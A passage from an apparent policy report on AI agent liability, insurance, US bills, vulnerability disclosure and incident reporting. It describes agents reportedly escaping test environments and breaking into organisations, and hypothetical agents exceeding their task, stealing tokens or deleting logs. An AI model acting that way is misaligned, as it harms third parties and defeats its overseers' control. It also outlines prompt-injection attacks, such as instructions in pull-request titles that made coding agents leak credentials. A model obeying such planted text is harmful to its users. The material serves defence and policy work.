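- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. It can also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- A contract can't exclude this liability.

A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which developers have known about for years.

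The wholesaler can't recover its €40,000 under the directive, because only people can claim, not companies. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss, and it excludes property and data used for business. A family could claim if a defective home agent destroyed photos the family had no copies of, or turned off the heating and the pipes burst.

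The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The wholesaler therefore depends on its contract and national law.

### What insurance can do

Insurance spreads a loss across many companies. It also rewards precautions if the insurer charges careful customers less or refuses to cover careless ones. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor login. An insurer could likewise ask whether an agent uses expiring credentials and whether a person approves payments to new accounts.

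Insurers have not yet settled on terms for covering agents. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, it has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover harm to others. Meanwhile, specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures, and one start-up, AIUC, combines this cover with a security standard and audits for agents.

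The loss from the forged invoice would normally fall under a crime or cyber policy. These policies often cover payments made through deception, but with a lower limit than for other losses, and some insurers pay only if the company first confirmed the new account by phone. Many policies also describe this kind of fraud as the deception of an employee. If the office assistant makes the payment alone, no employee has been deceived, so the wholesaler should get the insurer's position in writing before giving the assistant a payment key.

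Insurance for agents is difficult to price because insurers need to know how often losses occur, and nobody has good figures for agents. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent. If thousands of customers use the same model, one new attack could hit many of them in the same week. Insurers may respond by excluding the risk altogether, which would leave companies to bear the losses themselves, without premiums to guide their precautions.

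### The pending US bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main rules for frontier models | Effect on ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
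| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before release, with independent verifiers | Indirect, through the model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent evaluations, no binding federal safety standards | Indirect, through the model |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November. The outline also includes incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Jacobs's office. Its liability rule could help customers whose details the office assistant leaked, but the wholesaler might not count as a "third party" to a product it chose to use, so its loss could fall outside the rule. The government would almost immediately get emergency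 powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft left most deployers of AI outside its direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted in June. The draft applied to "frontier developers" with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's proposed bill has an even higher bar for harm. It would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. At $40,000 per forged invoice, it would take 25,000 successful frauds to cause $1 billion in damage.

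Two other proposals come closer to covering ordinary agents. In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (Framework by Settra, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's July package includes a measure on consumer AI agents. None of these bills would set minimum security requirements for a product like the office assistant.

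Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The three main bills would let states keep stronger rules. A draft from Senate negotiators, described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would have overridden state AI laws and given AI companies a federal duty of care. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law has to replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. ARI and its co-signatories fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A single rule would be cheaper for a small developer that sells nationwide. But if Congress overrode state laws on agents and regulated only frontier models, ordinary agents would have no AI-specific rules.

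### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

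The complaint alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

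OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. That other laboratories have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and it may support the claim that the danger was foreseeable.

The parties will have to settle how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff made the connection themselves while investigating an internal alert. The difference matters for judging the company's monitoring, though in both accounts OpenAI did not find out until days after the attack.

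Public nuisance is an unusual basis for a software case. It covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares, such as health and safety. California courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the state's nuisance law to opioid sales. A win for California would give public officials a way to act against unsafe AI testing without a specific statute. That ruling would not directly help the wholesaler, because one company's misdirected payment is a private loss.

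Bonta's broader argument is that people and businesses who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That fits the cheapest-cost-avoider principle, since OpenAI could have secured one testing environment far more easily than every possible victim could have prepared for its agents.

### How voluntary standards become binding

The choice between voluntary and mandatory rules may matter less than either side assumes. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue in a Technology Policy Institute paper that a voluntary NIST standard is likely to become binding in practice. Courts could use it to decide whether a company took reasonable care, agencies could write it into contracts, and insurers could require it for coverage. If NIST recommended a fixed check on new payment accounts, the wholesaler would struggle to explain to a judge or an insurer why its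 assistant had none.

Earlier NIST publications have followed this path. The agency issued its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as a voluntary guide, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. In 2018 Ohio gave companies that follow it, or one of several other standards, a legal defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. The US defence department made another NIST publication, on protecting sensitive government information, a condition of its contracts.

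Wallsten and Oh Lam worry mainly about competition. Several companies want NIST to base agent identity on designs they already use. If NIST chose one, other firms would have to rebuild their products around it, and the company behind it would gain a lasting advantage. The same could happen with certification schemes or a required enforcement layer. They don't think any firm can capture the process now, because the companies that replied to NIST work on many different parts of agent systems and none dominates.

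Standards writers can reduce the danger by specifying what a control must achieve. A rule that services must be able to tell an agent from its user and revoke the agent's access separately would allow most of the competing identity designs. Some shared formats are still necessary, since a bank can't accept a different kind of token from every customer. For these formats, NIST could favour open specifications that anyone may use for free, and it could require proof that products from several companies work together.

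## How should researchers report flaws in agents?

Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak privately and published the details only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The practice was developed for conventional software, where a flaw is usually in one product and a patch removes it. In an agent, the flaw may lie partly in another company's model and may be impossible to remove completely.

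### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an invoice makes the office assistant email company files to a stranger. Disclosure would normally go like this:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw on a test account and collects only as much evidence as the developer will need.
2. The researcher reports it to the agent developer. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts such reports without paying for them, while a bug bounty programme pays for valid ones.
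3. The developer reproduces the attack, rates its severity and works on a fix. If it doesn't respond, or if the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them and manage the timetable.
4. A CVE Numbering Authority gives the flaw an identifier in the CVE catalogue.
5. The developer releases the fix, and both sides publish the details.

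A CVE identifier lets everyone be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*. Security scanners also rely on it to warn users of affected versions. Under the program's *CNA Rules v4.0*, the authorities that assign identifiers include national response teams, researchers and bug bounty providers, but many are suppliers that assign them to flaws in their own products. A company is therefore often the first to decide whether its own flaw enters the catalogue.

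Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, a limit that Google's Project Zero team popularised. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely while attackers discover it. If the deadline is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before customers have a fix.

### One attack on three coding agents

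In October 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks proposed code changes on GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change. The agent ran the commands in the title and posted the output, including credentials, in a public comment.

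Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the work, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The same method worked on agents from Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

| Agent | Where the instructions were | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | Raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated its documentation | $100 |
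| Gemini CLI Action | A fake "trusted content section" in a bug report | Paid for the report | Undisclosed |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A comment in a bug report, invisible on the web page | First called it a known issue that it could not reproduce | $500 |

None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so a company still running an old version would get no warning from its vulnerability scanner.

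Almost every step of the process was difficult in this case. Several parties could have prevented the theft. The model followed a stranger's text, the scaffolding ran the commands and published the output, and the project's owner had given the agent valuable credentials. Anthropic built both the model and the agent, but an agent developer that buys its model elsewhere can repair only part of the system, and a researcher may not know which model the agent uses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that such developers either forward reports to the model developer or tell researchers which AI services they depend on.

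The same attack on an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time. A vendor that tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no success (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and may wrongly close the report. Testing a fix is difficult for the same reason. Even if the vendor had changed nothing, 20 attempts in a row would fail about 12% of the time. A useful report therefore states the model version, the settings, and how many attempts succeeded out of how many.

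The flaw affected three vendors, so no single deadline suited everyone. Anthropic paid its bounty in November 2025, four months before GitHub did. If Guan had published then, attackers could have used the method against the other agents. Shared flaws are common in coding agents. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists disclosures from August 2025 in which OpenHands had the same problems as Devin.

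Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a patch can block one route from malicious text to a harmful action and leave others open. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that the coding agent Cursor needed three rounds of patches in 2026 for the same underlying flaw.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Some vendors argue that weaknesses of this kind don't belong in a bug bounty programme. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes model security issues because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google says abuse risks are often inherent to a product's features. It also rejects jailbreaks, partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason to treat jailbreaks differently, but it doesn't apply to prompt injection, which lets a stranger harm the user.

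The opposing argument is based on consequences, since a thief can do the same damage with a stolen GitHub token whether the theft exploited a prompt injection or an ordinary programming error. Vendors' policies are closer to this view when they describe flaws by their effects. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data through an AI product accept reports of it.

Distinguishing a model's weakness from a product's vulnerability resolves much of the disagreement. Models tend to obey text from strangers, a weakness that no single patch removes. If that tendency lets a stranger steal a credential through a product, the product has a vulnerability, which its developer can often repair. Minutes from October 2025 show that the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get a CVE identifier. The working group that wrote the guide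 stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

Several prompt injection flaws already have CVEs. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, although customers didn't have to install anything. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a database page on this type of weakness, lists one for a GitLab flaw that let attackers steal the contents of private bug reports. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a more instructive case from August 2026. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools has a tool that normally asks for a person's consent before it runs code. A crafted prompt could make an agent call that tool through a second one, with a setting that skipped the consent request. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5 without having to make any model immune to prompt injection.

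A workable test is whether the vendor could change the product so that the attack no longer causes the harm. Guan's findings pass this test because Anthropic could, for example, keep credentials out of the process that reads strangers' text, or check the output before posting it. A report that a model sometimes obeys hidden text, with no harmful result, would fail the test and should go to the model developer's safety channel.

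Practice has slowly moved in this direction. In August 2026, researchers presented another attack on Claude Code, again through text on GitHub. This time Anthropic issued several patches and then assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). Amazon's cloud division had fixed a flaw in its coding agent Kiro by 3 April but did not publish the CVE and advisory until 22 July, as Hyrax notes. For those 110 days, users who had not updated had no public notice that they should.

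### What vendors' policies accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, from model developers to makers of AI applications. They drew the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and followed changes in the policies up to August 2025.

| Way to report a flaw | Share of the 264 vendors |
|---|---|
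| Bug bounty programme | 40% |
| Disclosure programme without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address or channel | 8% |
| None that the researchers could find | 36% |

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it. Three of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and one of the seven that took a position on hallucinations did. These numbers are too small to describe the industry, but they show that a researcher can't assume one vendor's rules apply at another.

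A disclosure policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet the company had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. This uncertainty mainly affects researchers, who have to decide whether to spend weeks on a report that the vendor may reject. They also risk legal action. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised some protection from it, compared with 18% of the others.

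Payment was less of an obstacle in bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Of 33 such programmes, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

Some vendors have since changed their rules. In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products. It pays for reports of attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak sensitive data, but still asks researchers to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback button. This roughly separates a weakness from its consequences. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of covered products to have a disclosure policy from December 2027, which will put legal pressure on the companies with no reporting channel.

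### Three proposals for reporting AI flaws

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and 32 other experts in fields such as security, machine learning and law proposed borrowing three practices from software security. They saw three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: the lack of a reporting culture, too few disclosure programmes, and no legal protection for outside evaluators.

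The first proposal is a standard flaw report. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company whose founder co-wrote the paper, lists its main fields as details of the system, timestamps, a description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The report must also state whether the flaw has already caused harm, which would make it an incident as well. A standard report is the easiest of the three measures to adopt, since researchers can start using it without anyone's permission. For agents, it should also include the success rate and a list of the tools and permissions the agent had.

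The second is for AI developers to run disclosure programmes and coordinate on flaws that transfer between systems. A central hub would send each report to every developer it concerns. With such a hub, Guan could have sent one report instead of three, and developers of similar agents he had not tested could have checked their own products. The CERT Coordination Center already does this for conventional software. The main drawback is that the hub would hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which would make it a target for attackers. Every additional company that receives a report also makes a leak more likely. The hub would need rules on who gets the full attack and who gets only a description of the mitigation.

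The third proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith researchers from legal action. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that many AI companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. A researcher who runs an attack 500 times to measure its success rate could break these terms. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

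### What HackerOne's safe harbour covers

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard promise for AI research in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue over authorised work.

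The promise covers research on behaviour specific to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and safety bypasses. Research on conventional software falls under an older HackerOne safe harbour, and a company can adopt either or both. HackerOne defines good faith as testing that aims only to find or correct a flaw, avoids harm, and serves mainly to make the product or its users safer. Extortion does not qualify. A company can't withdraw the protection because it dislikes the results, and it should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith.

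Two details limit the practical effect of HackerOne's AI safe harbour. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne switches on the older safe harbour by default in new programmes. Adopting it also doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the safe harbour badge and still exclude its agent from testing.

The larger limit is that a company can authorize testing only on systems it owns or controls. Even if the office assistant's developer adopts the promise, a test email could pass through another company's mail service, reach a model on a third company's servers and expose a real supplier's bank details, and none of those parties has promised anything. GitHub handles this by passing a researcher's findings to an affected third party only if that party first commits not to take legal action. A researcher can reduce the risk by using test accounts and invented data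 throughout, though a flaw that appears only in a live system may be impossible to study that way.

A safe harbour also would not help someone whose agent ends up in a third party's systems. WorkOS had not invited the researcher's agent that copied its records, and another company's promise could not authorise the access.

### Legal protection beyond private promises

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department can revise this policy, and it doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether an agent deceives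 its user may not be a security matter, although stealing a token through the agent clearly is.

Copyright law can also hinder researchers, because it restricts bypassing technical locks on software. The US Copyright Office allows this for security research under certain conditions but declined in 2024 to recommend a broader exemption for research on AI trustworthiness.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires every member state to name a response team to coordinate disclosure, but it doesn't give researchers immunity. Belgium and Portugal protect good-faith researchers by law under strict conditions, such as doing no more than necessary to prove the flaw. A researcher in one of those countries who tests an American company's agent may still be subject to American law.

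Only legislation gives researchers protection that binds everyone in a country, but private promises are quicker to adopt and can cover kinds of AI research that the law doesn't yet address. Vendors' ordinary policies are still narrower than either. Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to coordinate the timing and bars them from telling anyone else about a flaw until the company gives them notice.

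### More reports than people can check

Reports of flaws in agents join a queue that is growing for other reasons. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) predicted about 59,000 new CVEs for the year, with an upper bound near 118,000. In June it raised the estimate to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reported that the actual total passed that figure in September.

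Salivio also writes that the count up to April ran 46.3% above the earlier projection, but that figure exaggerates the gap. It matches the percentage in Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), where the baseline is a monthly series that totals only 43,757 for the year. The June estimate was just 11% above the median FIRST published in February.

Gamblin traced most of the excess to two organisations, and AI was not the main cause at first. GitHub published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, largely because it gave identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. The security company VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. CVEs credited to AI made up less than 1% of the total.

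Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, and concluded that AI was measurably speeding up both discovery and exploitation (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Many findings have not reached the public catalogue. VulnCheck had linked only 40 CVEs to Anthropic's researchers by early May, while Epoch AI (2026) cites Anthropic's later claim that its Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The gap suggests that checking and repairing flaws now takes much longer than finding them.

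VulnCheck calculated that just 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities have been exploited in the wild (Poireault, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so exploitation is rising much more slowly than disclosure. But someone still has to read each report to tell whether the flaw it describes is one of the few that are dangerous.

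The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the problem in July, and more than 700 people registered. Participants described duplicates, false positives and invented flaws, often in reports so long that a genuine finding was hard to spot. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the least time to deal with these reports. A report about an agent is particularly hard to check because a single run may not show whether the flaw is real.

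### Remedies and the future of the embargo

Maintainers at the forum asked for short reports with a working demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. This would shift work from the recipient of a report to its sender, which is reasonable when AI has made flaws easy to find. The maintainers also asked companies that depend on open-source software to contribute money and staff.

AI can help with repairs too. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. A bank with its own engineers and frequent releases is better placed to use AI this way than a volunteer. In a mailing-list discussion among open-source developers, Walton (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026) warned that a project relying on AI for triage needs thorough tests, because people will check less of the work.

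The CVE Program is also trying to make AI companies handle more of what their models find. It recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVEs to flaws that their models discover in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for a six-month trial:

- A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence.
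- The company must notify the supplier before publication and propose a fix where feasible.
- If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the AI company can assign and publish a CVE after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so.

The last condition prevents an unresponsive supplier from blocking an identifier. It could also hurt a volunteer who is away for a long weekend, unless the AI company follows the pilot's separate instruction to avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws. The forum reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme.

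Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, argued in the discussion that Walton joined that if one researcher's AI can find a flaw, another's probably can too. He was therefore tempted to stop keeping such reports secret while developers prepare a fix. This is a strong argument against leaving an easily found flaw unpublished for 90 days. However, Google's researchers also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit the flaws they reveal, so early publication helps only if users can protect themselves quickly.

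That condition favours different timetables for different agents. A developer that runs its agent entirely on its own servers can update every customer at once, so a short embargo puts customers at little risk. OpenClaw runs on its users' machines, and many users may take weeks to install a patch. For such agents, a researcher could first publish a warning with a temporary protection, such as switching off a tool, and withhold the working attack until most users have had time to update.

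## How should agent incidents be reported and shared?

A flaw becomes an incident once it has caused harm, and the people affected need to know quickly. In the July break-in, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for more than a week before anyone put the parts together. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Several laws require reports, though most were written for attacks by humans.

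### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026) point out in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, that the White House had told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to make sure that incident response standards cover AI.

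| Stage | Practices | What this could mean for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | A switch that suspends the assistant's credentials, and a drill in using it |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | An alert when the assistant contacts a new service |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; shut down unwanted activity | Copy the logs and memory, and stop the assistant |
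| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Repair the permission that failed before the next Friday run |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Call the suppliers whose details leaked, file any required report, warn other users |

Much of the advice on preparation addresses the kinds of failures seen over the summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others have said their models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations or websites. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, so that agents can't leave notes for later ones, and want agents to communicate only through intended channels. They also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit weak settings often.

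Another recommendation is that companies running agents give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help a victim only if the victim knew which company to contact, and neither Hugging Face nor WorkOS knew that at first.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt them. A wholesaler could easily adopt the drills and the off switch, but single-use infrastructure suits it less well because its office assistant needs to keep its memory from week to week.

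### What is a control incident?

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls and measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. In a near-miss, a control incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but didn't occur. An example would be the office assistant trying to pay an invoice that the clerk had put on hold, and the payment gateway refusing the payment.

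An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an agent hijacked by prompt injection as instructed, and don't regard its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They explain that an event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target.

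| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant email customer files to a stranger | Yes | No, because an adversary instructed it |
| The assistant pays disputed invoices that the clerk had told it to hold | Only if this breaks a law or a company security or use policy | Yes, if the payments are significant |
| A thief uses the assistant's stolen payment token | Yes | No, because the agent did nothing |
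| An agent steals a token on its own initiative and enters another company's system | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant misreads an invoice and pays €140 instead of €104 | No | Probably not, because the error is small and broke no control |

The first and second cases can look identical in a bank statement. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what the assistant read before it paid, which may take days. A company should therefore be able to report an incident before it knows its category.

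A hijacking can also turn into a control incident, for example, if the assistant sent the files as the attacker wanted and then deleted its logs without being told to.

The NSA's announcement blurs this boundary by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts that are "outside of the user's intent", which would include most hijackings. That description would also exclude an escape that affected nobody, which the practices count as a control incident. The practices' definition is better for finding causes, because a company prevents hijacking and overreach in partly different ways.

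### Do federal definitions fit an authorised agent?

In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic argued that the standard federal definition of a cybersecurity incident fits badly when an agent misuses access it legitimately has. The definition covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority". Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails from one person, and it instead deletes everything from last month and everything that person ever sent. The agent arguably had lawful authority, because the user gave it permission to delete emails. In other cases, no data is damaged or exposed, and the harm comes from the agent's actions.

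Anthropic discusses only the first half of the definition, but the October practices also quote the second half, which covers violations of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An agent that breaks its company's acceptable use policy can therefore cause a cybersecurity incident even if it had permission to use the system. This narrows the gap only for companies whose policies cover the behaviour, and few are likely to have a rule against passing on messages through calendar invitations.

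The objection matters more for CIRCIA, the US law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure. CIRCIA takes its definition from the Homeland Security Act. That definition also includes the words "without lawful authority" but lacks the second part about policies. If an electricity company's own agent shut down a control system it had permission to operate, the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

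The EU's NIS2 directive avoids the problem because it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, even if there was no attacker and the action was authorized.

The October practices provide some of the shared vocabulary that Anthropic asked for, but reporting forms do not yet reflect it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA published a new form that asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. "Insider threat" is the closest match for an agent that exceeded its task, but an analyst who searched that category for agent incidents would also find reports about dishonest employees.

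### Four reporting duties

| Law and who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting in force since 11 September 2026 |
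| NIS2: medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident, such as one causing severe disruption or financial loss | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | National response team or other authority | In force through national laws |
| California's SB 53: frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
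| US CIRCIA rule: critical infrastructure | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Not in force; final rule under White House review since 1 October |

Suppose the food wholesaler discovers at 3 p.m. on a Friday that its hijacked assistant has leaked the customer list. If the incident is significant under NIS2, the early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Saturday and the fuller notice by 3 p.m. on Monday. Under the GDPR, the company also has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The agent developer may have its own 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act if it sells the assistant as a desktop program and attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. That duty could depend on whether a prompt injection route counts as a vulnerability.

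The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or, under CIRCIA, reasonably believes that it has happened. A company that monitors its agents badly can therefore report later. WorkOS took five days to notice the agent in its sales tool, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

SB 53 has the widest gap between what it appears to cover and what it does cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the law's triggers, which include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first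 rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the narrower version a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the break-in. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting laws for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

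An SB 53 report can also be short. The statute, as published on CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That is enough for a regulator to count incidents but too little for a defender to block an attack. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so. From 2027, the state must publish anonymised annual summaries, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

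CIRCIA would cover far more organisations. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) cites an estimate of 316,000 across 16 sectors. The proposed rule exempts many small businesses, so an American wholesaler with 80 employees would probably not have to report. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

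### Who has to tell the victims?

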